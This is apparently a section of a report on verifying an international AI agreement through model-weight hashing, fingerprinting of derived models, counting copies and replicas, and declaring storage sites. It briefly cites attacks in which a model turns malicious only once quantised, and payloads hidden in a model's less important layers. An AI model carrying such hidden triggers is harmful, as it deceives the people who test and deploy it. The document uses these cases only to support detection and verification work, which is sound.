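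A small edit requires hashing the whole model again, which is still fairly quick. At half a gigabyte per second, one processor core would take about 67 minutes to hash Heron-2. Several cores could share the work by hashing different blocks.

### The same model with different bytes

Two files can contain what an engineer would call the same model and still have different hashes. The parties could remove some of these differences by agreeing on what to hash.

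| Change to Heron-2 | Does the file hash change? | Does behaviour change? | Could a hashing rule remove the difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split differently across files | Yes | No | Yes: hash the tensors in a fixed order |
| Encrypted | Yes | No, once decrypted | Yes: hash the decrypted weights |
| Converted from bfloat16 to a four-byte format | Yes | No, or barely | Yes: convert back before hashing |
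| Quantised to one byte per parameter | Yes | Usually a little | No |
| One weight changed in its last digit | Yes | Almost certainly not noticeably | No |

Developers will normally encrypt persistent copies to protect the weights from theft. Good encryption software adds fresh random data each time, so Heron-2's four persistent copies could have four different hashes. An inspector would therefore have to hash the decrypted weights, but State A may not want to decrypt them with foreign equipment present. Hashing them inside secure hardware is one possible solution. Once an inspector has confirmed what an encrypted file contains, inspectors on later visits need only check that the hash of the encrypted file is unchanged.

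Changing the number format is harmless if it loses no information. Converting a weight from bfloat16 to the standard four-byte format adds 16 zero bits at the end, and removing them restores the original exactly. Converting it to float16 can lose information, because float16 turns the smallest numbers into zero. An agreement could name one reference format for each model and accept only conversions that its parties can reverse.

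Quantisation discards information, so nobody can recover the original bytes. An inspector with access to the original model who knew the exact tool and settings could repeat the process and compare the hashes. Sharif proposes a signed record for this purpose, containing the hashes of both models and of the quantisation tool, and the size of the errors in each layer. This record links the two models, but their hashes still differ.

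A full-precision model and its quantised version should have separate hashes. Sharif cites research from 2025 on attacks in which a model seems harmless at full precision but behaves maliciously once somebody quantises it. The attacks succeeded 88.7 per cent of the time. If both versions shared one identity, a safety test of the full-precision version could wrongly count as a test of the quantised one.

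The problem in the last row is the hardest to fix. The edit can be tiny. In bfloat16, the smallest possible increase to a weight of 1 is about 0.008. Rounding every weight before hashing would hide many small edits, but not those that push a weight across a rounding boundary. To two decimal places, for example, 0.1249 rounds to 0.12 and 0.1251 rounds to 0.13, although they are almost equal. Among a trillion weights, many lie very close to such a boundary, and State A could deliberately push one across it to change the hash.

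### What a match and a mismatch prove

Suppose that an inspector finds a file at Site 3 with the hash 7c1e…b94d. To conclude that it is the declared Heron-2, the inspector relies on four premises:

1. The equipment really hashed the file in the vault.
2. It followed the same rule that State A followed for its declaration.
3. Nobody has altered the value in the registry since then.
4. Nobody can find two different files with the same SHA-256 hash.

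If all four are true, the bytes covered by the rule are identical to the declared ones. The fourth is the best supported, because more than two decades of attempts to break SHA-256 have failed. The first is the easiest to attack, because a rigged computer could display the expected hash without reading the file.

A matching hash does not show whether the file is the only copy, whether it is the model that answers users' requests at Site 2, or what the model can do. State A could fill a drive with random numbers and declare their hash as Heron-2's, and the drive would pass every later comparison.

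A mismatch supports a weaker conclusion than a match but needs fewer assumptions. If the first three premises hold, at least one byte must differ, because SHA-256 always gives the same output for the same input. The cause could be a different model, a deliberate edit or a disk fault that flipped one bit out of 16 trillion. A Merkle tree helps to tell these apart. After such a disk fault, all but one of the 477,000 blocks would still match, whereas in an unrelated model almost none would. A careful cheat could defeat this check by making a tiny change in every block.

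### Lists of permitted and banned models

Suppose an agreement bans Heron-2 and puts its hash on a list. If State A changes the last digit of one weight in its copy, a search for the banned hash will no longer find that copy. Antivirus companies have long had the same problem with lists of malicious files, because attackers can alter a program slightly before each use. A list of banned hashes would mainly catch people who did not think to edit the model they copied.

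The same property becomes useful if the agreement lets a data centre load only models whose hashes are in the registry. State A could then get an undeclared model past the check only if the model had the same hash as a declared one. Even if State A prepared both models in advance, finding such a pair would take about 2¹²⁸ hash evaluations. Editing a file would only draw attention to it, because its hash would match no entry and State A would have to explain it.

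Model signing already makes lists of approved models possible, so an operator doesn't need to recognise every bad model. CoSAI describes organisations that decide which models may run on their computers by checking signed claims from publishers they trust. Sharif's draft includes an optional comparison with "known-good" versions.

A permitted list creates more work for honest states, because every checkpoint, fine-tuned model and quantised version they want to run needs its own entry. Software could file these small entries automatically, but some will be late or wrong, and inspectors will have to deal with innocent mismatches. Published models are even harder to list, because thousands of people modify them without telling anyone.

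The parties would also have to decide which files to check. A commercial cloud holds billions of files that are not models, and its operator cannot explain each one to a foreign inspector. Checking only the files that operators load into large groups of accelerators at declared sites would be more practical, but it would miss models stored on a drive in a ministry or held in a hidden data centre.

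### Whether easy edits make hashes useless

State A can change a model's hash by editing one weight, so hashes are largely unreliable for identifying copies that State A has not declared. If inspectors found a slightly edited Heron-2 on the ministry's drive, its hash would not match the registry entry, and they would need a similarity test to connect the two. State A would still have to explain why a ministry had 2 terabytes of weights that matched no entry.

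The objection fails for declared copies, because State A gains nothing by changing the hash of a file that inspectors expect to match its declaration. Suppose that it declares Heron-2 on 31 March, and inspectors arrive in September to test what the model can do. State A might prefer to show them a weaker version, but that version's hash would not match the one declared in March, and the inspectors would find the mismatch before they began testing.

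A hash's sensitivity to small edits helps inspectors detect tampering. C2PA describes attacks that insert a malicious payload into a model's less important layers with little effect on its accuracy. Inspectors who only compared test scores could miss such a change, but the model's hash would differ.

State A could still cheat from the start by declaring the weaker version as Heron-2. The hash would match in September, and the inspectors would test the wrong model. But if State A later moved the real Heron-2 to a site where inspectors check hashes, the file's hash would match no entry in the registry, so State A would have to run its best model somewhere else.

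## Recognising an edited model when its hash has changed

If the hash of the weights on the ministry's drive matches no registry entry, the file could be Heron-2 with one weight edited, Heron-2 after months of further training, or a model that State A built separately. To tell these apart, the inspectors need a model fingerprint, a measurement that stays similar after modest changes to the weights.

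Unlike a hash comparison, which is exact and practically free of error, a fingerprint comparison gives a degree of similarity, so somebody has to decide how much similarity counts as a match. Any threshold will produce some false positives, in which unrelated models match, and some false negatives, in which related models don't.

A watermark is a signal that a developer deliberately inserts, for example by training a model to give a secret reply to a secret prompt. Some researchers also call this a fingerprint. *From Bits to Beliefs* (2026) inserts such a signal and tests it after fine-tuning, merging and quantisation. Watermarks help companies prove that a rival has copied their model. They suit a treaty less well, because State A would have to mark its own models and would have a strong incentive not to mark one it meant to hide. Fingerprints in the narrower sense rely on traits that ordinary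 training produces.

### Comparing the weights directly

A model keeps traces of the random weights it started from, even after a very long training run. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) uses these traces to test whether two models started from separate random weights.

Each layer of a language model computes thousands of intermediate values, called hidden units, and each unit has its own row of weights. The order of the rows is an accident of the random start. Further training changes the numbers in a row but leaves the row in its place, so row 500 of a fine-tuned model still resembles row 500 of the original. In two separately trained models, the rows have no reason to line up. The test has five steps:

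1. Take the same matrix of weights from the same layer of both models, and measure how similar each row of the first is to every row of the second.
2. Pair the rows one to one so that the total similarity is as high as possible.
3. Calculate how closely the pairing follows the original order. If d is the difference in position between two paired rows and h is the number of rows, Spearman's rank correlation is r = 1 − 6Σd² / (h(h² − 1)).
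4. Convert r into a p-value, the probability of a correlation at least this high if the models were unrelated.
5. Combine the p-values from all the layers into one.

In a layer with four rows, if rows 1, 2, 3 and 4 of one model pair with rows 1, 2, 3 and 4 of the other, r = 1. If they pair with rows 3, 1, 4 and 2, the squared differences add up to 10 and r = 1 − 60/60 = 0. The models in the main experiment have 11,008 rows in each layer, so the rows of unrelated models have practically no chance of pairing up in their original order.

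That experiment compared 21 published models with the same 7-billion-parameter Llama design, making 210 pairs. All 69 related pairs had extremely small p-values, below 10⁻³⁰⁷ for those listed in the main results. For unrelated pairs, the p-values should spread evenly between 0 and 1. When Zhu and colleagues compared Llama 2 with four unrelated models, the p-values ranged from 0.16 to 0.88. Inspectors could therefore choose their own false-positive rate. For example, a cut-off of 0.01 would wrongly match one unrelated pair in a hundred. This guarantee holds as long as one of the two models was trained in the usual way, so inspectors wouldn't have to trust whoever made the other.

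Fine-tuning did little to hide a model's origin. Llemma, a mathematics model, still matched Llama 2 after training on another 750 billion tokens (words or word fragments), more than a third of the amount used to train Llama 2. By contrast, two models trained on the same data from different random starts did not match.

A second version of the test compares the values that hidden units produce while the models process sample text. It works even when the models have different designs. Zhu and colleagues used it to work out which layers Meta had probably kept when it cut Llama 3.1 8B down to make Llama 3.2 3B. Experiments support this version's false-positive rate, but there is no mathematical proof of it.

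### Quantised and merged copies

Quantisation shifts almost every weight, but only slightly. *modelDNA* (Adil and Aamir, 2026) describes a tool that, among other measurements, samples weights at the same positions in two models and calculates the cosine similarity of the two samples. This is 1 for identical samples and close to 0 for unrelated ones. A four-bit copy of the open model Mistral 7B scored 0.998 against the full-precision original and 0.003 against an unrelated model of the same shape.

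At four bits or fewer, however, the tool cannot distinguish a quantised copy from a lightly fine-tuned one. It can identify the parent model, but an inspector would still have to find out what State A had done to it. Fingerprints can also be based on whole matrices instead of individual weights. *Model-intrinsic, Weight-level, and Training-free Spectral Fingerprinting for Large Language Models* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) summarises matrices by their singular values, which describe how strongly a matrix stretches its inputs in different directions. The paper reports that a model's fingerprint stays similar after instruction tuning, quantisation and pruning, which removes parts of a model.

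Developers also merge models, usually by averaging the weights of several that share a base. If a merged model is 60 per cent one parent and 40 per cent another, any sample of its weights is roughly the same mixture, and a regression can recover the proportions. The creator of one merged model had published the proportions of its three parents as 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30. Adil and Aamir estimated 0.371, 0.347 and 0.291 from the samples alone. The method needs a list of candidate parents, and the proportions are misleading if the true parent is missing from it. A registry could supply the list, but State A's undeclared models would not be on it. *FNF* (2026) instead traced a merged model to its three sources by comparing patterns of activity inside the running models.

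Adil and Aamir matched all 13 models in their main benchmark to the right parent and had no false matches in 107 comparisons with unrelated models. This is weaker evidence for a treaty than it sounds, because a test with a true false-positive rate of nearly 3 per cent would have about a 5 per cent chance of producing no false matches in 107 comparisons. Detection rates also vary widely between methods. Zhang and Goldstein (2025), in *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology*, used one benchmark to compare five methods based on weights or internal activity. At a false-positive rate of 1 per cent, the weakest detected 37 per cent of related pairs and their own detected all of them.

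### Comparing only the answers

A state may refuse to show its weights but let inspectors query the model. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) presents a test for this situation. The test relies on the observation that a fine-tuned model often still picks the same next token as its parent.

The tester sends the suspect model and its possible parent the same random prompts, avoiding any with an obvious continuation, such as "To be or not to". For each prompt, the tester records only the first token of each reply. The statistic is the share of prompts on which the two models give the same first token. Unrelated models sometimes agree too, so the tester also measures how often the suspect agrees with several control models that are known not to be its parents.

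Suppose the suspect model on the ministry's drive agrees with Heron-2 on 400 of 1,000 prompts and with the closest of ten control models on 300. A standard test for comparing two proportions gives z = 4.7, which would happen by chance about once in 700,000 trials. If the closest control had agreed on 370 prompts, z would be only 1.4, which would prove little. The tester declares a match only if the suspect agrees with Heron-2 more often than with each control model, by a statistically significant margin. Ten comparisons give ten chances of a fluke, so the smallest of the ten p-values must be below 0.005 instead of the usual 0.05, and the limit then rises step by step for the others.

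Nikolić and colleagues tried this on more than 600 models with 30 million to 4 billion parameters. With 3,000 prompts, they found 80 to 90 per cent of the true parents. Of the matches they declared, 90 to 95 per cent were correct. This second figure depends on how many related models the benchmark contains, so it would be lower in a registry where almost every pair is unrelated.

Using more prompts did not remove the false matches, because the test also picked up fainter similarities, including those between models that had merely been trained on similar data. The choice of control models mattered even more. When the researchers used only four random controls on their more varied set of models, fewer than 10 per cent of reported matches were correct.

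The test is also less reliable when the two models receive prompts in different formats, as often happens with a raw model and a chatbot. In *Stemma*, Zhang, Safronov and Martin (2026) retested it on 770 pairs drawn from 56 models of up to 14 billion parameters, including fine-tuned, merged and quantised versions. At a false-positive rate of 1 per cent, the older test detected 19.4 per cent of related pairs.

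In a test by its developers, Stemma detected 87.8 per cent of pairs of related models. The method uses 40 multiple-choice questions that the original model reliably gets wrong in an unusual way, and counts how often the suspect model chooses the same wrong answers. In one example, a chat version of the open model Qwen2.5 7B gave the same answer as the original to 39 of the 40 questions, while an unrelated Qwen model did so for only 10.

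### What a state would have to show

| Test | Needed from the declared model | Needed from the suspect model |
|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues, first version | Weights | Weights |
| Adil and Aamir | A stored fingerprint of about 1.5 megabytes | 100 to 300 megabytes of readings from a 7-billion-parameter model |
| Nikolić and colleagues | Answers to prompts | Answers to prompts |
| Zhang and colleagues | The probability of each possible answer | Answers in text |

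Comparing answers reveals the least about a model, but it requires someone to run the model. If State A ran it in its own data centre, inspectors would have to trust that the answers came from the file on the ministry's drive.

The two sides could compare weights in a facility they both trust. State A would bring the drive and a declared copy of Heron-2 to an offline computer that neither side controlled alone. The computer would check the declared copy's hash against the registry, compare the two models, release only the result and then erase its memory. The computer would not need to be powerful. Adil and Aamir fingerprint a 7-billion-parameter model in about two minutes without an accelerator, and Zhang and Goldstein compare one pair of matrices at a time.

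As with hashing, the hard part would be building a computer that both sides trusted. States could instead deposit fingerprints with their declarations, so that only the suspect file had to be brought in. A fingerprint reveals some of a model's design, such as the number of layers, so a state might agree to deposit one only if it stayed sealed inside the facility. The experiments so far have used models whose weights anyone could download, and none of the tests described here has been tried on a state with secrets to protect.

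### False matches among thousands of models

A registry with a separate entry for every version of every model could easily reach 5,000 entries. Comparing every pair would take 5,000 × 4,999 / 2 = 12,497,500 comparisons. The table gives the number of false matches to expect if none of the models were related.

| Comparison | Number of pairs | At a 1% false-positive rate | At 0.01% | At 1 in 10 billion |
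|---|---|---|---|---|
| One file from a drive with every entry | 5,000 | 50 | 0.5 | Practically 0 |
| Every entry with every other | 12,497,500 | About 125,000 | About 1,250 | 0.001 |

Real registries would also contain related models. If the 5,000 entries formed 500 families of ten, each family would have 45 pairs, giving 22,500 related pairs in total. At Zhang and colleagues' detection rate of 87.8 per cent, inspectors would find 19,755 of them, along with about 124,750 false matches, so about one match in seven would be genuine.

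A match from a test with a 1 per cent error rate is therefore a reason to look more closely, but it is far too weak to prove a violation. Repeating the test might not help, because two models that gave similar answers the first time would probably do so again. Inspectors could use the models' answers to select suspicious pairs and then compare their weights. With the first test by Zhu and colleagues, they could set the cut-off at one in 10 billion and still catch pairs like those in the experiment, whose p-values were hundreds of orders of magnitude lower. But that low error rate depends on the test's assumptions, and confirming it by experiment would require comparing billions of unrelated pairs.

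Even a genuine match can have an innocent explanation. If two states fine-tuned the same published Llama model, their versions would match although neither had taken anything from the other. Zhu and colleagues note that their tests do not distinguish a parent and its offspring from two models with a common ancestor. If the file on the ministry's drive matched Heron-2, State A could still try to show that the file was a declared derivative or that both models came from a published one. Zhang and colleagues advise against basing enforcement on their scores alone, and recommend considering them alongside development records and other technical evidence.

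### Where to set the cut-off

A dispute in July 2025 showed how hard a similarity score is to interpret on its own. An anonymous group reported a correlation of 0.927 between weight statistics of Pangu Pro MoE, a model from the Chinese company Huawei, and those of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 14B. Huawei denied deriving its model from Alibaba's. According to Adil and Aamir, people argued about the score for days until somebody compared it with scores for unrelated pairs of models, which were roughly 0.3 to 0.7. No neutral party could rerun the analysis.

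An agreement would need to settle such questions before any accusation, by naming the test, the comparison models and the cut-off. It could also allow an uncertain result. Adil and Aamir's tool reports a match only at an estimated probability of at least 0.90 and labels anything from 0.50 to 0.90 as unresolved. In their benchmark, the lowest score for a related pair was 0.94 and the highest for an unrelated pair was 0.66. They chose a high cut-off because they consider a false accusation worse than a missed match. States that feared a hidden model more than a diplomatic quarrel might prefer a lower one.

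No cut-off would catch everything. A state that knows which test the inspectors use may be able to defeat it. A model trained from random initial weights on Heron-2's answers may have weights that don't resemble Heron-2's at all.

The parties would also have to decide how much change turns a derivative into a new model under the agreement. Fingerprints cannot settle this, because they measure ancestry and not ability. Llemma still matched Llama 2 after training that had made it much better at mathematics, and a version of Heron-2 damaged until it was useless might match the original just as well.

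## What counts as a copy

Hashes and fingerprints help inspectors identify the model in a file, but to check the rest of a registry entry, inspectors also need to know what counts as a copy. Heron-2's entry lists four persistent copies and up to 600 inference replicas. Two honest inspectors could examine the same machines and reach totals hundreds of times apart if they used different definitions.

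One workable definition of a copy is any data from which its holder could recover all of a model's weights without training, using only what the holder controls. In a declaration between states, the holder is the state together with the ministries and companies under its jurisdiction. Data that meets this definition counts as a copy whether it is on one disk or twenty, and whether or not it is encrypted.

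### The copies a large developer holds

| Kind | Where it is | What it is for | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Master file | The developer's main storage | Reference version of the model | As long as the model is in use |
| Backup | A separate vault or data centre | Recovery after a fire, fault or attack | Months or years |
| Regional replica | Storage in another region | Supplying the servers there | While the region offers the model |
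| Research copy | A research cluster | Fine-tuning and experiments | Often longer than intended |
| Cloud partner's copy | Another company's storage | Running the model on the partner's chips | As long as the contract |
| Disk cache | A drive in each serving machine | Fast restarts | Until other data replaces it |
| Memory cache | A server's ordinary memory | Even faster restarts | Until other data replaces it or the power fails |
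| Inference replica | The memory of the accelerators | Answering requests | Minutes to months |

The first six are persistent copies. A memory cache isn't a persistent copy, because it disappears when the power fails, and it isn't an inference replica, because it doesn't answer requests. An agreement would therefore have to mention it separately. *HydraServe* (2025) describes software that creates such caches by fetching weights into a server's memory before the program that will use them starts.

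A cloud partner's copy is outside the developer's own buildings. OpenAI said in October 2023 that it did not distribute unreleased weights outside the company and its partner Microsoft, according to VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*. If both companies are in the same state, that state declares all the copies, but it has to ask both companies about them.

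Research copies are the easiest to lose track of. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American research organisation RAND, sets out five levels of security for developers. At the second level, a company's network may contain several untracked copies, for example because researchers copied the weights to another server. At the third level, the company keeps the weights in a few centrally managed places, and employees cannot simply make another copy. A developer at the second level would have to search its network before it could tell its government exactly how many copies it has.

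### Why replicas appear and disappear

When somebody sends a question to a chatbot, a router passes it to one of the service's replicas, which works on many requests at once. The replica keeps its intermediate results for each conversation in the same chip memory as the weights. *MOLT* (2026) describes a deployment of a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model in which these results varied between about 4 and 15 gigabytes in less than four minutes. If too many requests arrive, users have to wait, so the operator needs more replicas.

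An autoscaler is software that adjusts the number of running replicas. *Grammar Concept Annotation at Scale* (2026) describes a small one that can run between one and eight replicas and aims for four simultaneous requests per replica. It waits 10 minutes after adding capacity and 20 minutes after removing it. In a load test, the service grew to five replicas and later shrank to one.

Huawei's platform starts a replica in five steps, according to *DeepServe* (2025). The system reserves machines, starts the software, loads the weights into the chips, prepares the remaining memory and announces the replica so that requests reach it. The third step creates the new copy. The platform can keep machines waiting after the second step, ready except for the weights, and these machines would not count as copies. *Cross-Model Autoscaling for Shared LLM Serving* (2026) describes a "warm-sleep" state in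 which a replica's weights are removed from the chips and reloaded when demand returns. A sleeping replica would not count either, but the file it reloads from would.

Loading a model's weights takes long enough that operators keep cached copies near the chips. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) estimates that loading DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model of about 671 gigabytes, from remote storage takes more than five minutes, or about 43 minutes if eight replicas load it at once through the same connection. Loading from a local drive is much faster. *λScale* (2025) reports a little over 30 seconds for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, and loading from a server's ordinary memory takes roughly a tenth of that.

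When demand falls, the autoscaler removes replicas and the operator can use the chips for other work. The disk caches usually remain, so the number of files on disk may not change while the number of replicas rises and falls several times a day.

### One fleet, three totals

As an illustration, suppose State A's developer runs A-018, the version of Heron-2 at one byte per parameter, on 50,000 accelerators. The weights take up 1 terabyte. Each server has eight accelerators with 192 gigabytes of memory each, or 1,536 gigabytes in all. It can therefore hold one replica, with 536 gigabytes left for conversations. The fleet has 6,250 servers and, at full use, 6,250 replicas. Each server also has a disk cache, and the developer keeps 14 master and backup files.

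| Counting rule | Calculation | Copies |
|---|---|---|
| Master and backup files only | 14 | 14 |
| All persistent copies | 14 + 6,250 disk caches | 6,264 |
| All persistent copies and all replicas | 14 + 6,250 disk caches + 6,250 replicas | 12,514 |

A state that counted its master files, backups and replicas but left out the caches would also report 6,264, so two states could declare the same number while counting different things. Heron-2's entry has this problem, because its figure of four persistent copies is correct only if the servers at Site 2 have no disk caches or the agreement exempts such caches.

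DeepSeek published figures for a real fleet in DeepSeek AI Insights' *DeepSeek-V3 / R1 Reasoning System Overview* (2025). Over 24 hours in February 2025, its V3 and R1 models together used 278 servers at peak and 226.75 on average, with eight Nvidia H800 chips in each. The invented fleet is about 22 times as large as that peak of 2,224 chips. DeepSeek used fewer servers for the service at night and gave the rest to research and training. If demand for A-018 varied as much, the invented fleet would hold about 5,100 replicas on average.

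The assumption of one replica per server does not fit DeepSeek's fleet, because a server's eight H800s have 640 gigabytes of memory, less than R1's weights need. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) describes a reproduction of DeepSeek's system on 12 servers of eight chips each. If DeepSeek had used groups of that size, its 278 servers would have made about 23. Systems of this type use some chips to process the prompt and others to generate the answer, and both sets of chips need the weights, as *Potential Applications of HBF in LLM Serving Systems* (2026) notes. The fleet would then have held at least 46 complete sets of weights, far fewer than one per server.

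Newer hardware fits the assumption better. In *FlashBoot*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) loaded DeepSeek-V4-Pro (1.6 trillion parameters, 805 gigabytes on disk) onto a single server with four chips. At four chips per replica, 50,000 chips would hold 12,500 replicas. The example's figure of 6,250 is plausible for current machines, but an inspector couldn't calculate it from the number of chips alone.

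### Hard cases

A single copy of a model can be split across many servers. R1 is a mixture-of-experts model, which means that many of its weights are in blocks called experts, and it uses only a few of these for each word fragment. For the stage that writes answers, Huawei's engineers spread R1 over 320 dies (the pieces of silicon inside chips), usually with one expert on each. The dies together hold one copy, although none could run the model alone. Operators also duplicate heavily used experts, and LMSYS's *Together with SGLang* (2025) describes software that rearranges experts among servers while the service is running.

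Inspectors could count how often each block of the model appears at a site and take the lowest number. If 200 experts appear once and 56 appear twice, the site has one complete copy. State A could exploit this rule by keeping one block elsewhere, which would reduce the site's count to zero. The agreement would therefore also have to cover incomplete sets of blocks. RAND warns that even a quarter of the weights of a mixture-of-experts model might provide dangerous capabilities.

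**Fragments on many disks.** Some large storage systems cut a file into 10 fragments and calculate 4 more, so that any 10 of the 14 can be used to rebuild it. If State A stores each fragment of a model on a different disk, no single disk holds the model, but State A still has one copy. If it puts seven fragments at each of two sites, neither site can rebuild the model alone. State A can still rebuild it by combining fragments from both sites, so it should declare one copy and name both sites.

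Storage software can also change the count. On CloudMatrix384, eight replicas with separate memory caches need eight cached copies of the model. Huawei's shared memory pool stores one copy in blocks across many servers and supplies all eight replicas from it. By using the pool, State A could reduce its count of cached copies from eight to one and still run the same service.

**An encrypted file whose key is elsewhere.** If the backup at Site 3 is encrypted and the key is at the developer's head office, State A controls both, so it has a copy. The distance hardly matters, because a typical key is 32 bytes long and can be read out over the telephone. If another state holds the only key, State A cannot recover the weights, so the file is not yet a copy under the definition. It still belongs in the registry, because it would become a copy as soon as State A obtained the key.

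Deleting a file often removes only its entry in the disk's index, and the data stays until the computer writes over it. A deleted file that State A could still recover counts as a copy until State A can show that it has erased the data. Old versions of a model can also survive in caches after an update. On CloudMatrix384, they disappear gradually as the system makes room for other data.

A-018 is a quantised version of Heron-2. Nobody can recover Heron-2 exactly from A-018, so a file of A-018 is not a copy of Heron-2. It is less clear whether a file of Heron-2 is a copy of A-018. Under a literal reading of the definition it would be, because State A could quantise Heron-2 at any time without training. To avoid counting the same file twice, the agreement could assign each file only to the entry whose hash it matches.

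An inference replica may not match the hash of any entry. In the FlashBoot tests by Zhu and colleagues, the 805-gigabyte file took up 868 gigabytes in chip memory, because the software arranges the weights in a layout suited to the chips and repeats some of them on each chip. If inspectors could reverse these changes exactly, the replica would count as a copy under the same entry as the file.

### Four ways to count

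| Rule | What it reveals | What it costs | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count every instance | How heavily the state uses each model, hour by hour | Constant updates and the exposure of commercial and military demand | Hidden copies |
| Count persistent copies only | How many files a thief could take | A search for forgotten copies | Scale of use; hidden copies |
| Set a ceiling for each site | The most replicas a site may run | Few updates, but some disclosure of capacity | Changes below the ceiling; hidden copies |
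| Count the systems that hold decryption keys | Who can turn stored files into a working model | Encryption of every file and access to key records | Unencrypted copies and secretly copied keys |

Operators could count every instance with fairly little effort, since they already keep detailed logs. *A Year in LLM Serving* (2026) analyses 6.12 billion requests to one commercial platform, using records that identify the instance that answered each request. The greater drawback would be the information the counts disclose. Demand for these services follows regular cycles, according to *Hierarchical Prediction-based Management for LMaaS Systems* (2025), so a rival with hourly counts from State A could notice an unusual surge and might connect it with a military or intelligence operation.

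Persistent copies change less often. At RAND's third security level, several people, including a senior executive, must approve any copying of the full weights. The company also sets the number of copies in advance and records the operation. A developer that followed this procedure would already have most of the information needed for a registry, as would one that kept the internal registry described in the EU Code.

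Disk caches are hard to handle under this rule. If the agreement counts them, each new server changes the declaration, but exempting them lets State A leave 6,250 complete files out of its total, and someone could take the model by removing one of those drives.

If a state declares a ceiling on replicas, it can start and stop them without filing a new report. The ceiling has to specify the model version, because the same chips can hold more replicas of one version than of another. The chips that hold 600 replicas of Heron-2 at Site 2 could hold 1,200 of A-018, which needs one server per replica instead of two. State A might declare a high ceiling to hide how many replicas it runs, but inspectors who knew the number and type of chips at the site could reject a ceiling above what those chips could hold.

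Ceilings become impractical when a service uses thousands of small sites. The platform studied in *FineServe* (2026) combines about 10,000 GPUs from more than 4,000 computers around the world. States could avoid this problem by agreeing not to run covered weights on such platforms.

Counting keys would reveal the least about demand. RAND recommends that developers encrypt stored weights and hold the keys in a key management system, which controls who can use them. The 6,264 files in the example might all depend on two such systems. State A could declare both systems and let inspectors see the records of who had used the keys. This would not cover replicas, because chips normally hold the weights unencrypted. Confidential computing would protect the weights while the chips use them, but RAND judged in mid-2024 that it was not ready for production. It would also be very hard for State A to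 prove that nobody had written a key down.

A combination would probably work better than any single rule. State A could give exact numbers for master files, backups, regional replicas and research copies, set a ceiling for caches and replicas at each site, and list its key management systems. It would then have to update the declaration when it made a new backup but not when the autoscaler started a replica.

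### Whether one hidden copy makes the count pointless

The objection is correct about possession, because a state that hides a single copy still has the model, however accurately it counts the rest. Suppose that inspectors confirm 12,513 of State A's 12,514 copies and the last is on a drive in a ministry. State A could delete all the confirmed copies and rebuild its fleet from the drive. In the FlashBoot tests, Zhu and colleagues copied an 805-gigabyte model from one server's chips to several others at once in about 0.32 seconds. Limiting the number of copies would not weaken State A either, since it could do as much with seven master and backup files as with 14.

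The number of replicas shows roughly how much work a state can do with the model. If one replica can handle 100 tasks at once, the fleet can handle 625,000. State A could hide a copy on one drive, but to use it on that scale, the state would also have to hide about 50,000 accelerators.

Counting chips would be simpler and would give inspectors similar information, but it would show only the maximum a state could run. DeepSeek had the same chips day and night, but fewer of them were answering users' requests at night. A replica count would show how many chips State A had assigned to Heron-2 at a particular time.

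The number of replicas would still be only a rough guide to how much a model is used. One cloud platform described in *MOLT* aims by default to keep its chips 60 per cent busy, deliberately leaving some capacity idle. The number of replicas also depends on how quickly the operator wants to answer requests. In *ServeGen* (2025), two ways of simulating the same workload led to estimates of 25 and 12 instances for the same speed target, and the real workload needed about 24. A foreign analyst who estimated requests from the number of replicas could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

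The number of copies also affects the risk of theft. If each copy has the same independent probability p of being stolen in a year, the chance of losing at least one of n copies is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 1 in 1,000, that chance is about 1.4 per cent for 14 copies and 99.8 per cent for 6,264. This matters to other states because whoever stole Heron-2 from State A might use it against them.

The second figure is too pessimistic for a real fleet, because the risks are not independent. The 6,250 disk caches share the same guards and software, so they are either all safe or all exposed, and a thief needs only one. Adding another thousand identical servers would therefore increase the risk much less than the formula implies.

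RAND points out that even if the rest of a system is well defended, a thief can still take the weights from a less secure copy, such as a backup, a researcher's local copy or a checkpoint left over from training. It cites the case of a US Department of Veterans Affairs employee whose stolen laptop held copies of personal data on 17.5 million veterans and serving personnel. Perfect security on the department's main database would not have prevented the loss. A separate line for one research copy on an ordinary server would be more useful for judging the risk of theft than the total of 12,514.

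## Declaring storage sites without exposing them

Heron-2's entry lists three sites: the developer's data centre, a commercial cloud and a backup vault. Before State A could list them, the parties would have to agree on what counts as one site. A site could be as small as a cage (a locked enclosure around a few racks of servers) or as large as a cloud region (a group of data centres that a cloud company sells under one name).

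| Unit | What inspectors would have to search | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud region | Several buildings, perhaps tens of kilometres apart | A copy can change buildings without any change to the declaration |
| Building | One structure with guarded entrances | Other companies' machines may be inside |
| Hall | One large room of racks | The disks may be in one hall and the chips in another |
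| Cage | A few racks | Cables run to neighbouring cages, and each rearrangement requires an update |

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997 and administered by the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), has states declare a factory's location at several levels rather than choosing a single unit. Under the rules in OPCW's *Destruction of Chemical Weapons Production Facilities and Its Verification*, a state gives the factory's address, the location of the complex and the factory's place within it, down to the building and structure number. The state also names the owners and every company that has run the factory since 1946. A weights declaration could likewise give the complex, the building and the server cage, with the owner and operator of each.

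A site's boundary also has to account for data. A workable definition is the smallest enclosed space that contains every device that stores or runs the declared weights, that people can enter only through controlled doors, and that data can leave only through listed connections. Two halls joined by a private cable could then count as one site if State A listed every connection out of the pair.

### Shared, foreign and military sites

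Suppose that Site 1 is a cage in a building where 40 companies rent space. If State A declares the whole building, inspectors may have to examine the machines of 39 companies unconnected to Heron-2. If it declares only the cage, they can skip those companies' machines, provided that no other customer uses the machines in the cage. Cloud companies often put several customers on one machine, but RAND (2024) rules this out at its third security level and above for devices that store weights.

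In the MIRI report *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) advise states to build AI data centres separately from other computing. For example, inspectors might want to estimate a site's activity from its electricity use, and another tenant's power-intensive machines would make that estimate unreliable. Scher and Thiergart consider this separation highly feasible within one to two years.

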